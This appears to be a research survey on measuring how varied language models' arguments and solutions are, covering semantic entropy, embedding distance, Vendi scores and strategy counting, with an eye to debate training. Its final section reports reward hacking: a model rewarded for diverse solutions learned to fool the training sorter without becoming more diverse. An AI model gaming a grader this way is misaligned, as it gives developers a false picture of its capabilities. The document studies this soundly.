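*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods on biographies and on texts about science and geography. Methods that turn claims into questions did poorly at separating true claims from false ones, rarely scoring above 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. One reason is that many questions have several correct answers. Katherine Ryan is a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer, so a question about her profession can produce different answers that are all true. The question "What is wrong with this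 solution?" can also have several correct answers.

A simpler method in the same comparison scored between 0.67 and 0.79. It takes each claim from one response and checks what share of the other responses entail it. This is easier to adapt to debate. Researchers could extract every distinct objection from eight critiques and record how many critiques contain it. A critique with three objections would count towards all three. The shares can add up to more than 1, so they aren't a probability distribution and the entropy formula doesn't apply to them directly. But researchers could compare the shares between checkpoints to see which objections have become rarer, which they can't learn from a single entropy figure.

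### Semantic entropy in reinforcement learning

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) use semantic entropy to order a model's training problems. Before training, they sample eight solutions to each maths problem, group those with the same final answer, and calculate the probability-weighted semantic entropy. They treat low entropy as a sign of an easy problem, and train the model first on the lower-entropy half of the problems and then on the rest. During training, they also penalise changes to low-entropy tokens, with a stronger penalty on the tokens most responsible for entropy collapse.

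Ordering the problems helped by itself but added little once the token penalties were in place. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ordering raised average accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition from 16.5% with ordinary GRPO to 20.4%. The token penalties alone raised it to 25.0%, and the two together raised it to 25.2%. Across six benchmarks, adding the two-stage order to the penalties gained 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points. A three-stage order did worse than no order on all six.

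Cao and colleagues group responses by final answer, so their semantic entropy, like answer entropy, misses differences in method. They describe a high value as a sign of diverse reasoning paths, but a model that used a single method and made a different arithmetic error each time would score close to the maximum. Wang, Xu and colleagues applied a different measure, also called semantic entropy, to planning phrases.

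Cao and colleagues calculate semantic entropy only once, on the untrained model, and track token entropy during training. After training, their model solved 70% of the 2024 AIME problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 50% for ordinary GRPO. This gain is evidence of wider search, but it could come from using more methods or from carrying out the same ones more reliably. To tell which, they would have had to group the solutions by method and calculate semantic entropy at several checkpoints.

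## Measuring the spread of arguments with embeddings

To calculate semantic entropy, a program has to classify whether two texts mean the same thing, and it often gets this wrong with long critiques. Embedding dispersion instead treats similarity as a matter of degree. An embedding model turns each critique into a vector, a list of numbers that works like a position in space, and researchers measure how far apart the vectors are. This takes little compute, but the vectors can also be far apart because the critiques differ in topic, wording or length, and these differences can affect the distance more than a difference in strategy does.

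### Vectors and cosine similarity

Developers typically train an embedding model on texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Training brings the vectors of matching texts closer and pushes other vectors apart. The usual measure of how similar two vectors u and v are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the vectors. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

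Measuring the spread of 100 critiques of one solution takes 100 runs of the embedding model and some simple arithmetic, while grouping them by entailment can take thousands of model runs.

### Mean pairwise distance

The simplest measure of spread is the average distance between two speeches in a sample. With eᵢ as the vector of speech i and n speeches, it is

D = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

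*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) calculates this figure for each prompt separately and then averages over prompts. For critics, it makes sense to calculate it for each solution and then average over solutions, because pooling critiques of different solutions would mostly measure how much the solutions differ.

Eight critiques make 28 pairs. For the early and narrow critics of the cubic solution, suppose that two critiques are 0.15 apart if they share a strategy and 0.20 apart if they don't (both figures are invented). The early sample has two critiques for each of four strategies, so only four pairs share a strategy and the mean distance is 0.193. In the late sample, seven critiques use one strategy and the eighth uses another, so 21 pairs share a strategy and the mean falls to 0.163.

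If training also makes the late critic vary its phrasing more, critiques with the same strategy might be 0.20 apart as well. The mean distance then rises to 0.20, above its early value, although the critic has stopped using two of its four objections. With q as the share of pairs that have the same strategy,

D = q · d(same) + (1 − q) · d(different)

When the debater narrows its range of strategies, q, the share of argument pairs that use the same strategy, rises from 1/7 to 3/4. If d(same) and d(different) stay at their original values, the mean distance D falls by only 0.03, because the two are just 0.05 apart. A rise in d(same) from 0.15 to about 0.19 would cancel this fall. To detect this, researchers could have people label some pairs from each checkpoint as using the same strategy or different ones, and track the two distances separately.

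Unlike semantic entropy, mean pairwise distance isn't biased by small samples. Its estimates are noisier with eight critiques than with 100, but they are the same on average.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that behaves more like a count. It starts from a table K of the similarities between every pair of n texts, with 1 on the diagonal. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of K/n, the Vendi score is

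VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The exponent is the von Neumann entropy that Nikitin and colleagues use in kernel language entropy, but computed from cosine similarities instead of entailment labels. The score ranges from 1, when all the texts are identical, to n, when they have nothing in common. Friedman and Dieng describe it as the effective number of dissimilar items. If critiques had similarity 1 within a strategy and 0 between strategies, the early sample would score 4 and the late one 1.46, which are the exponentials of their strategy entropies, 1.39 and 0.38 nats.

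With the invented distances, the Vendi score falls only from 2.17 to 1.98. If paraphrasing then raises the same-strategy distance to 0.20, the score rises to 2.24, so, like the mean distance, it fails to show the narrowing. It also counts four strategies as about two texts, because all the critiques are so similar.

The Vendi score is better than average dissimilarity at detecting near-copies. Friedman and Dieng compared 2,500 molecules from each of several generative models. One model ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last by Vendi score. Many of its molecules formed clusters of identical or nearly identical copies. A critic with a few memorised speeches could produce a similar pattern. For example, eight critiques made up of four unrelated pairs of duplicates have a mean distance of 0.857 and a Vendi score of 4. Eight different critiques, each 0.857 from all the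 others, have a Vendi score of 7.55.

Vendi scores for real arguments can be very low. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model each write a response and then revise it twice after reading the others' responses. The copies cooperated rather than competing before a judge, and the model then picked the best response. The process was repeated 15 times per prompt, so the highest possible score was 15. On argumentative essays, Qwen3-8B scored 1.52 when it wrote alone and 1.47 after debate, a difference about as large as the reported standard deviations. Giving each copy a different style of thinking, and showing it only the two responses furthest from its own, raised the score to 2.24. Essays on the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary, which makes their vectors similar whatever they argue, so a score of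 1.5 doesn't mean that the essays contained only one or two arguments.

The Vendi score also depends on sample size, since n texts can't score above n. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) deals with this by drawing equal-sized samples from the early and late parts of 1,000-round conversations between language models. The score divided by its maximum fell slightly, from 0.716 in the early samples to 0.696 in the late ones. Researchers comparing checkpoints should likewise use the same number of critiques per solution.

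Neither measure accounts for quality. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can get a high Vendi score and recommend reporting a measure of quality alongside the score.

### Repetition within a debate

Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, used embeddings to measure whether later speeches in a debate return to earlier arguments. Lai prompted existing models to debate without training them to, so the study can't show how debate training changes a model's arguments. It does test an embedding measure on debate transcripts.

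Four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3) debated 71 motions from the World Universities Debating Championship, with two models on each side. Every debate had eight turns, from opening statements to closing speeches. The models debated each motion in English, Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, for a total of 426 debates, and each model kept the same role in all six versions of a motion. Llama 4 Scout split each turn into one to four argument units, and an embedding model turned the claim in each unit into a vector.

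The prior-argument similarity of a unit a is its similarity to the closest unit b from any earlier turn, by either side:

r(a) = max cos(e(a), e(b)), over all units b from earlier turns

A turn's score is the average of r over its units. In a debate about art, GPT-5.5 claimed that the quality of art can be "assessed objectively", and two turns later DeepSeek claimed that it can be "evaluated objectively". The similarity between these two claims was 0.997.

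Prior-argument similarity measures variety within a debate, not across repeated samples of the same turn. A critic that made the same objection once in every debate could therefore get a low similarity score. For debates with a single critique, researchers could instead compare each unit with units from other critiques of the same solution. They would need to fix the number of comparison units, because the best match tends to be closer when there are more candidates. Lai's scores rose as earlier arguments accumulated.

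#### The gap between Chinese and English

With the embedding model BGE-M3, average prior-argument similarity was 0.662 in English and 0.708 in Chinese, a gap of 0.047. Two other multilingual embedding models, multilingual-E5-large and LaBSE, gave gaps of 0.053 and 0.047. Chinese scored higher than English for each of the four debaters under all three embedding models, and the gap persisted when Lai compared each unit with a fixed number of earlier ones. The other four languages scored below English with BGE-M3 but above it with the other two embedding models.

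Part of the Chinese–English gap comes from how embedding models represent the two languages. When Lai machine-translated the Chinese debates on 30 motions into English and measured them again, the gap with BGE-M3 fell from 0.047 to 0.009. Translation can itself change the score, so Lai also translated the English debates into Chinese and back. The translated Chinese debates scored 0.014 higher than these back-translated English debates, and the gap was also positive with the other two embedding models. Some difference in content therefore seems to remain, but it is much smaller than the original gap.

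#### What human readers found

Annotators labelled 200 pairs of English or Chinese claims, each pairing a claim with an earlier one from the same debate. The four labels were new, topically related, partial repetition or extension, and substantive repetition. The annotators agreed on 83% of the pairs, but the rank correlation between their labels and BGE-M3 similarity was only 0.195. A randomly chosen repeated pair had a higher similarity than a randomly chosen non-repeated pair 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

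A language model that read the same pairs ranked them better, with a correlation of 0.553, but was a poor substitute for the annotators. It labelled 167 of the 200 pairs as new, while the final human labels included no new pairs.

The match is weak partly because a debater often has to restate a claim to answer it. In a debate about subscription services, two claims that subscriptions take away consumers' control of what they pay for had a similarity of 0.778, and both annotators called this substantive repetition. In another debate, a claim about the risks of specialised funds had a similarity of 0.759 to an earlier claim but turned the earlier claim's point against it. Lai had DeepSeek classify 200 pairs from the highest-scoring tenth of all pairs. It labelled 28.5% as redundant restatement, 35.0% as rebuttal and 36.5% as refinement or extension.

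Lai concludes that prior-argument similarity is useful as an average over many debates but can't identify individual repetitions. When Lai ran ten of the motions three times, the average Chinese–English gap was 0.060, 0.043 and 0.054. But the gap on one motion was 0.102 in the first run and 0.020 and 0.024 in the other two, so the score isn't reliable for a single debate either.

Averages can also mislead if the same similarity score means different things in the two groups. In Chinese, 13.7% of argument units were in the top tenth, compared with 6.3% in English. Lai combined figures like these with the human labels to estimate that substantive repetition was about five percentage points more common in Chinese. The estimate assumes that a given score indicates repetition equally often in both languages, but DeepSeek labelled 40% of the English pairs in the top tenth as redundant and only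 17% of the Chinese ones. Multiplying these shares by the rates above suggests that about 2.5% of all English units and 2.3% of Chinese ones were both redundant and in the top tenth. One model's labels for 200 pairs don't refute Lai's estimate, but they make it less certain that the Chinese debates were more repetitive. The same problem could arise when comparing two checkpoints if training changed a debater's style.

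#### Asking for new arguments

In a second set of 426 debates, Lai told each speaker to introduce at least one argument, example, causal mechanism, trade-off or effect on some group that had not yet come up. This lowered prior-argument similarity in all six languages under all three embedding models, by 0.015 to 0.025 with BGE-M3. The total number of argument units rose slightly, from 13,118 to 13,223, so the drop in similarity didn't come from making fewer arguments. The Chinese–English gap stayed about the same.

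Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then rated the 284 English and Chinese debates from 1 to 10 without being given the similarity scores or told which debates had the extra instruction. It tended to rate less repetitive debates higher. An increase of 0.01 in similarity was associated with ratings 0.16 points lower for the development of arguments and 0.10 points lower for their final quality.

The instruction reduced similarity by about the same amount in English (0.023) and Chinese (0.020), but the ratings didn't all improve equally. The rating for development rose by 0.90 points in English and 0.96 in Chinese. The rating for final quality rose by 0.76 in English but only 0.27 in Chinese, an increase that was not statistically significant. Developers who reward debaters for low similarity could end up with speeches that avoid earlier points without answering them.

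### Topic and stance

Embedding models mainly represent what a text is about. In *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024) note that these models group texts well by topic but struggle to separate opposing views on it. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) measured the problem by using embedding models to retrieve arguments that support or attack a given claim. On one test set, 33.5% of the arguments retrieved with Qwen3-Embedding-8B were about the right claim but took the wrong side. For Instructor-XL, the figure was 41.1%. Both models can be given instructions about what to retrieve, but the part about stance had little effect. Adding an instruction such as "compare the type of objection" may therefore do little to make the embeddings reflect strategy.

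Negation causes similar errors. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compares a sentence with one of similar meaning and with its own negation. Most of the models tested failed to place the similar sentence closer to the original than the negation. In one model, the original's similarity was 0.82 to the similar sentence and 0.94 to the negation.

Comparing critics only with critics avoids most of this problem, but prior-argument similarity compares claims across the two sides. Two critics can also contradict each other while using mostly the same words, as in "no permitted x, y and z reach this value" and "permitted x, y and z reach this value, but a smaller one exists". An embedding model may place these two different objections closer together than two differently worded versions of the first.

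Further training can make an embedding model more sensitive to stance but worse at matching topics. When Sparacino and colleagues trained Qwen3-Embedding-8B to separate supporting from attacking arguments, its stance errors on the same test set fell from 33.5% to 3.9%. But on another set, the share of retrieved arguments with the right stance and the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%, an effect the researchers call topical collapse. Training on a mixture of wrong-stance and wrong-topic examples reduced this effect for this model. Researchers could similarly train an embedding model on critiques labelled by strategy, but they would need to check that it still worked on new kinds of problem.

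### Removing the topic

Differences in topic make critiques of different solutions especially hard to compare, because the vocabulary of the problems separates the critiques' embeddings even when they share a strategy.

*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) describes the same difficulty in a collection of political texts, where the distance between embeddings depended partly on whether the texts were bills or tweets. Removing the directions in the vector space that predict the source improved both clustering and search. A simple version for critiques would be to subtract each problem's average vector from the vectors of its critiques.

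Subtracting a problem's average embedding can remove strategy along with topic. If a critic always uses the same strategy on a given problem, that strategy is part of the average, and subtracting the average leaves only differences in wording. The risk is greater when researchers don't know which property to remove. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) tests a method that sorts embeddings into clusters and removes whatever distinguishes the clusters. If this method were applied to critiques of one solution and the clusters happened to match the critics' strategies, it would erase the differences in strategy. Researchers who train debaters don't have to guess which property to remove, because they know which problem each critique addresses.

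In *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis*, Heldring and Torres (2026) use a language model to split each argument into premises and a conclusion, and compare these instead of the text. The similarity of two arguments is a weighted average of the share of premises they have in common and the share of their conclusions' logical consequences they have in common. On a classification task with a collection of arguments from IBM, vectors based on this similarity did better than several standard embeddings. But critiques of the same solution all conclude that it is wrong, so with equal weights, two critiques with no premises in common would still have a similarity of 0.5. The method also detects shared premises but not shared warrants, and two critiques that use the same strategy on different solutions would have almost no premises in common.

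### The choice of embedding model

The reversals for Arabic, Spanish, French and Russian in Lai's study show that changing the embedding model can change the direction of a result. The models mostly agreed about which turns within a language were more repetitive, with rank correlations between 0.70 and 0.83, but each gave some languages higher scores overall. When Lai repeated the same debates, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.009 for BGE-M3 and 0.043 for LaBSE. The LaBSE figure is almost as large as the Chinese–English gap.

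*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ideas from people were more diverse than ideas from GPT-4o, both by embedding distance and by category counts. But embeddings exaggerated the gap, which in standardised units was 2.4 to 3.3 times as large by embedding distance as by category counts.

Other measures have sometimes matched human judgments of variety better than embedding distance has. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated the diversity of sets of five stories produced by three training methods. A model trained to recognise diversity matched their ranking of the methods better than cosine distance did. Lee and colleagues found that cosine distance failed to capture differences in approach between maths solutions with any of the four embedding models they tried.

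## Sorting arguments into strategies and counting them

Entailment models often separate critiques that differ only in detail, and embedding models can place two different objections closer together than two versions of the same one. Strategy clustering tries to avoid both problems by having a person or a language model read the critiques and group those that make the same kind of argument. Researchers can then count the groups and read their members to learn how many objections have disappeared and which ones. But the count depends on how the sorter decides that two arguments match and on how many critiques the researchers sample. A poor choice of either can make a critic appear to use a wider range of strategies when the range is actually narrowing.

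### From speeches to groups

Kenton and colleagues identified their trained critic's main strategies through a partly automated reading of debates. That is enough to name the strategies, but comparing checkpoints requires counting them. Researchers would sample the same number of critiques of each solution from every checkpoint, extract the argument units, group those that match and count the groups. They would also check some of the sorting decisions against those of human coders.

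In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a model extract one main argument and a list of supporting arguments from each of several thousand essays. One of the researchers checked the model's extractions for 30 essays and found that all 30 main arguments and all 134 supporting arguments appeared in the text.

Extraction can also miss arguments. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared three prompts for splitting a model's answers into claims. Claims from one prompt scored 4.69 out of 5 for quality, but the prompt missed an average of 0.25 relevant claims per passage. Claims from another scored 4.58, and that prompt missed an average of 0.06. Wright and colleagues chose the first because they cared more about accurate claims than a complete list. Researchers looking for lost objections should probably choose the second, because the critic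 will seem to have stopped making a rare objection if the extractor overlooks it.

A model can find matching arguments by comparing two at a time or by sorting a whole batch at once. Kim and colleagues compared pairs, labelling each one equivalent, strong overlap, weak overlap or different, and counted the first two labels as a match. The supporting arguments in 30 debates required 294,765 comparisons, which cost about $300. Lee and colleagues had a model sort solutions to maths problems, up to eight at a time. The model then sorted one representative from each group, which merged groups that had appeared in more than one batch.

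Pairwise labels don't always produce consistent groups. In Kim and colleagues' data, when argument A matched B and B matched C, A matched C only 64% of the time. Sorting whole batches avoids such contradictions, but only by forcing each argument into a single group.

The sorter's instructions also determine how finely it divides strategies. In early trials, Lee and colleagues found that their sorter often separated solutions because of differences in notation or an extra checking step, so they told it to merge groups when in doubt. Researchers should use the same sorter and the same instructions for every checkpoint.

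### Fixed lists and groups found in the data

Researchers can write a list of strategies before reading the critiques, or let the sorter form groups from the critiques. A fixed list gives every checkpoint the same categories and, like Walton's critical questions, can include strategies that a critic never uses. If the list includes "derives the true minimum" and no late critique does this, researchers will see a count of zero for that strategy.

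For some tasks the list can be exact. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of problems with several valid solutions, such as colouring the points of a graph so that no two neighbours share a colour. A program checks each response and identifies its solution, so differences in wording can't affect the count, but nobody has such a program for critiques.

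For harder problems, people have to write the list of methods. In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected published solutions to 20 AIME problems, typically three to five for each, and merged those that shared a core idea. They then measured what share of the listed methods appeared among a model's correct answers in 32 attempts. On one geometry problem with five listed methods, the model they started from found two.

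A fixed list can't describe an argument nobody expected. When Kim and colleagues asked models for varied essays, between 40% and 52% of each model's main arguments matched nothing the human writers had said. All of these would have fallen under "other" in a list drawn from the human essays.

Groups found in the data can include new arguments, but the sorter may group one batch differently from another. In a varied batch of critiques from an early checkpoint, it might put two proofs that the proposer's value is unattainable into one group. In a batch from a late checkpoint, where nearly every critique makes that objection, it might separate them by method of proof, and the late critic would seem to have gained a strategy. Researchers can prevent this by having the sorter group a mix of critiques from both checkpoints without knowing which checkpoint each came from. They can then use those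 groups as a fixed list for sorting the remaining critiques, with an "other" category that someone reads.

### Counting at equal sample size

Argument coverage is the number of distinct strategies in a sample of fixed size. If a critic wrote M critiques and nᵢ of them use strategy i, the expected number of strategies in a random subsample of N is

cov@N = Σ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, N) / C(M, N)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the fraction is the chance that the subsample misses strategy i. Lee and colleagues use this formula with N = 16 and up to 64 solutions per problem.

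In the running example, the eight early critiques of the cubic solution use four strategies twice each. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight, and 15 of them leave out any given strategy, so the expected number of strategies among four critiques is 4 × 55/70 ≈ 3.14. The late critiques split seven to one, so any four of them include the favourite objection. Half of the choices also include the other objection, so the expected number is 1.5.

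Strategy counts should be compared only between samples of the same size. A pair of early critiques contains 1.86 strategies on average, while the full set of eight late critiques contains two. A researcher who compared these two counts would wrongly conclude that the critic had become slightly more varied.

Kim and colleagues use a different measure, the unique rate. This is the expected share of arguments in a sample of size m that match no other argument in the sample. For a group G in which argument i matches dᵢ others,

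U(m) = (1/|G|) · Σ C(|G| − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(|G| − 1, m − 1)

The formula needs only the pairwise matches, so it works even when they don't divide the critiques into separate groups. Each early critique matches one other. For any given critique, there are 35 ways to choose the other three in a sample of four from the remaining seven, and 20 of these leave out its match, so the unique rate is 20/35 ≈ 0.57. Among the late critiques, the one about the insufficient condition is always unique and the other seven never are, so the rate is 1/8, or 0.125.

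With a sample size of eight, the comparison reverses. The early unique rate is zero because every early critique now has its match in the sample, while the late rate is still 0.125.

| Measure | Early critic | Late critic |
|---|---|---|
| Expected strategies in 4 critiques | 3.14 | 1.50 |
| Strategies in all 8 critiques | 4 | 2 |
| Unique rate at size 2 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| Unique rate at size 4 | 0.57 | 0.125 |
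| Unique rate at size 8 | 0 | 0.125 |

If researchers sampled repeatedly from the two critics' underlying probabilities, the reversal would still occur on average, with the narrow critic having the higher expected unique rate in samples of 15 or more. A critic that uses four strategies equally often soon repeats them all, while a strategy with probability 1/8 is more likely to appear just once. Fixing the sample size is therefore necessary but not enough to compare repertoires by unique rate. Argument coverage is a safer measure, or researchers can keep m small.

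At size two, the unique rate is simply the chance that two critiques use different strategies. d'Aliberti and colleagues use the same quantity but calculate it only over correct answers:

D = 1 − Σ q²

Here q is the share of correct answers that use a given solution. It excludes wrong answers because a model that is right more often can find more distinct solutions even if its correct answers are less varied. Suppose one critic makes a sound objection 20% of the time and divides those objections equally among four strategies. Another makes a sound objection 80% of the time but uses one strategy for seven-eighths of its sound objections and a second for the rest. Eight critiques from the first contain 1.35 distinct sound strategies on average, and eight from the second contain 1.57. But the chance that two sound objections from the same critic use different strategies is 0.75 for the first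 and 0.22 for the second.

Both comparisons are useful. The second critic exposes slightly more kinds of flaw per eight critiques because it is reliable, but its range is narrower.

### When equal samples still mislead

Counting strategies in a fixed number of critiques understates large differences in how many strategies critics have. Eight critiques from a critic with four equally likely strategies contain 3.6 distinct strategies on average, and eight from a critic with 40 contain 7.3. The second critic has ten times as many strategies but appears to have only about twice as many.

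Wright and colleagues deal with this problem by estimating each sample's completeness with a formula similar to Good–Turing's, then shrinking the more complete samples until all are equally complete. In the example, eight critiques cover about 90% of the first critic's probability. Covering 90% of the second critic's takes about 91 critiques, which contain 36 strategies, and this restores the ratio of ten to one.

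They applied this method to 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. Each model answered 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, which produced 1.7 million responses and 70 million claims. A program grouped claims that entailed each other. Comparing every pair would have taken too much computation, so the program compared each claim only with the six whose embeddings were most similar to its own. In a trial, 98.4% of the matches were among those six.

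Wright and colleagues measured diversity as the exponential of the entropy over groups of claims. Newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. GPT-5 had the highest average diversity of any model, 2,621, but the top web pages from a Google search on the same topics averaged at least 3,110. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, and giving a model search results made its claims more varied.

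These figures count claims, not strategies, so the upward trend doesn't show that newer models argue in more ways. But the method of equalising completeness would work just as well for strategies.

### Human writers and language models on the same questions

Kim and colleagues compared human and model arguments on questions that people had already debated in print. They took 195 debates, with 1,039 essays, from *Room for Debate*, a *New York Times* series in which several invited writers answered the same question. They added 448 longer essays from 61 forums in the *Boston Review*. They left out questions whose answers change quickly, because the models wrote years after most of the human authors.

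Five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax, answered the same questions. For the basic comparison, each model saw only the question and wrote several essays, and the researchers chose one representative main argument from them. In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments. The sample size was five or the number of human writers, whichever was smaller. In the *Boston Review* forums, the figures were 78.6% for humans and 18.4% for models.

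One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument. Other human writers argued that ideas of hygiene differ between cultures, that religious purification is a search for the sacred, or that trying to control every mess in suburban life is futile.

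The 3.4% figure mainly shows that different models make the same argument most often. Choosing one representative essay per model removes any variety in the model's other essays, while the human figure includes every writer's argument. Editors who invite several writers presumably also want them to disagree. The gap is therefore weaker evidence about the range of arguments a single model makes, which is what matters for a debater.

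A second experiment comes closer to measuring that range. Kim and colleagues asked each model to write a set of essays whose claims and supporting arguments differed as much as possible. The share of unique main arguments within each model's set was 45% for GPT, 53% for MiniMax, 58% for Claude, 63% for DeepSeek and 82% for Gemini. The human figure, calculated over all the writers in each debate, was 61.9%.

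Despite their variety, the models' arguments missed many of those that people make. Each model recovered 50% to 55% of the distinct human main arguments, and Gemini, with by far the highest unique rate, recovered 55%. All five models together recovered 73.9%. They found 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single writer had made. The arguments they missed tended to be narrower, more specific proposals. If the same holds for critics, asking for variety will produce common objections more easily than the unusual one that may be needed to expose a particular flaw.

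The models could have seen the older debates in training, so Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on the six most recent *Boston Review* forums, some of which appeared after the models' training data ended. The unique rate was 84.0% for humans and 35.6% for models, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the gap.

The models' supporting arguments were also less varied than the humans'. In 16 debates where people and models had reached the same main argument, 41.0% of the human supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. If only equivalent arguments count as matches, and strong overlaps don't, the figures rise to 94.9% and 60.6%. Humans have the higher rate either way, but changing the threshold moves the models' rate by 51.5 percentage points, which is more than the gap between humans and models at either threshold, so a unique rate means little unless researchers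 also report what they counted as a match.

Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including reward models trained on human preferences, and found that all six tended to prefer essays whose main argument also appeared in other essays. For human essays, this preference held in 59% to 75% of debates. Common arguments may be better, but the study didn't measure whether they were. If a debate judge has the same preference, training will reward the critic for making familiar objections, which might narrow the range of arguments it makes.

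### How well the sorting matches human judgment

Before trusting a model's groups, researchers need to know how often people agree with the model and with each other. Two researchers on Kim's team labelled 100 pairs of main arguments. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.61 with all four labels and 0.80 when they only decided whether a pair matched. The model agreed with each of them on 93% of these simpler decisions, slightly more often than they agreed with each other (90%).

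Lee and colleagues asked people to judge whether two correct solutions to a maths problem used the same approach. Solutions counted as different if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently, or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of pure geometry. Seventeen annotators labelled 80 pairs, with two annotators per pair, and the researchers settled disagreements. The annotators agreed on 80% of pairs overall, with 91% agreement in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability.

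GPT-5.2, the model that did the sorting, matched the final labels on 85% of pairs. It was wrong on only two of the 64 pairs where the annotators agreed, so it differed from the researchers' ruling on ten of the 16 disputed pairs. The model is reliable when the answer is clear to people, but it separates strategies differently when people are unsure. Claude Sonnet 5 also scored 85%, but matched fewer of the clear cases (89%) and more of the disputed ones.

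Sorting errors can bias a comparison between checkpoints, because the same mistake has a larger effect on a narrow critic. Suppose the sorter wrongly gives one late critique its own group, leaving groups of six, one and one. The expected number of strategies in four critiques rises from 1.5 to 2. If it makes the same mistake with one early critique, the expected number rises only from 3.14 to 3.36. Over-splitting therefore makes the narrowing look smaller than it is, which is another reason to have people label pairs from every checkpoint.

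Researchers can also use a validated sorter to test other measures of diversity. Lee and colleagues built pairs of solution sets in which one set had exactly one more approach than the other, and checked whether each measure gave the more varied set the higher score. They tested measures based on word overlap, embeddings, the share of distinct equations, and individual reasoning steps. All of them distinguished one approach from two reasonably well, but they did much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four.

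Part of the reason is that correct solutions to a problem repeat its conditions, set up the same variables and format the answer in the same way, which hides the parts that differ. Rewording causes the opposite error. Small changes in wording and notation were enough to push two solutions with the same approach further apart than two with different approaches. These measures might detect that a critic now raises only one objection, but they would probably miss a drop from four objections to three.

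### Approaches lost in training

Lee and colleagues used the sorter to measure how reinforcement learning changed the number of approaches. They used 150 problems that have at least three workable approaches, and counted only correct solutions. The expected number of approaches in 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 before training to 1.79 after GRPO for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 1.96 to 1.76 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Single-attempt accuracy on a set of olympiad problems rose from 15.2% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 19.1% to 37.1% for the larger.

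Methods designed to preserve diversity didn't prevent the loss. One of them, DIVER, gives correct solutions extra reward for differing from the others in wording. The smaller model's solutions became more varied in wording between steps 25 and 100, but 80.6% of that gain came from greater variation among solutions with the same approach. The expected number of approaches with DIVER was 1.52, lower than with ordinary GRPO.

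When Claude did the sorting, the number of approaches still fell during training, from 2.13 to 1.79 with GRPO, but DIVER's figure was almost the same as GRPO's, at 1.76. The gap between DIVER and GRPO therefore depends on the sorter, unlike the drop during training.

d'Aliberti and colleagues found a similar loss without using a model to sort. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three methods on five kinds of problem, and the chance that two correct answers differed fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training, the figure was as low as 22.

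Losing approaches hurts performance in practice. Lee and colleagues gave models plans for different approaches and compared sets of 16 solutions that followed one plan with sets that followed four. Individual solutions were equally good on average in both. With four plans instead of one, the 3-billion-parameter model's chance of producing at least one correct solution in 16 rose from 81.7% to 86.2%, and its majority-vote accuracy rose from 58.1% to 64.9%.

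All these experiments concern maths and programming, where researchers can use a program or an answer key to discard wrong solutions before counting strategies. In a debate, someone also has to judge which objections are sound.

### Making diversity the reward

If a model can count strategies, developers could reward a debater for using more of them. Lee and colleagues tried this with maths solutions. During training, a second model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, grouped the correct solutions to each problem by approach, and solutions in larger groups received smaller bonuses. In one version, each solution in a group of n received a bonus of 1/√n.

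The number of approaches fell further with the bonus than without it. GPT-5.2, whose counts played no part in training, found between 1.43 and 1.50 approaches among 16 correct solutions in the three versions with the bonus, compared with 1.79 for ordinary GRPO. The sorter used in training gave higher counts, between 1.66 and 1.79. Before training, GPT-5.2 had given the higher count, 2.30 compared with 2.03 from the training sorter.

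Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that only the training sorter would classify as different. The best evidence is that one version of the bonus scored higher than ordinary GRPO with the training sorter (1.79 against 1.70) but well below it with GPT-5.2 (1.50 against 1.79). However, the experiment covers only one small model.

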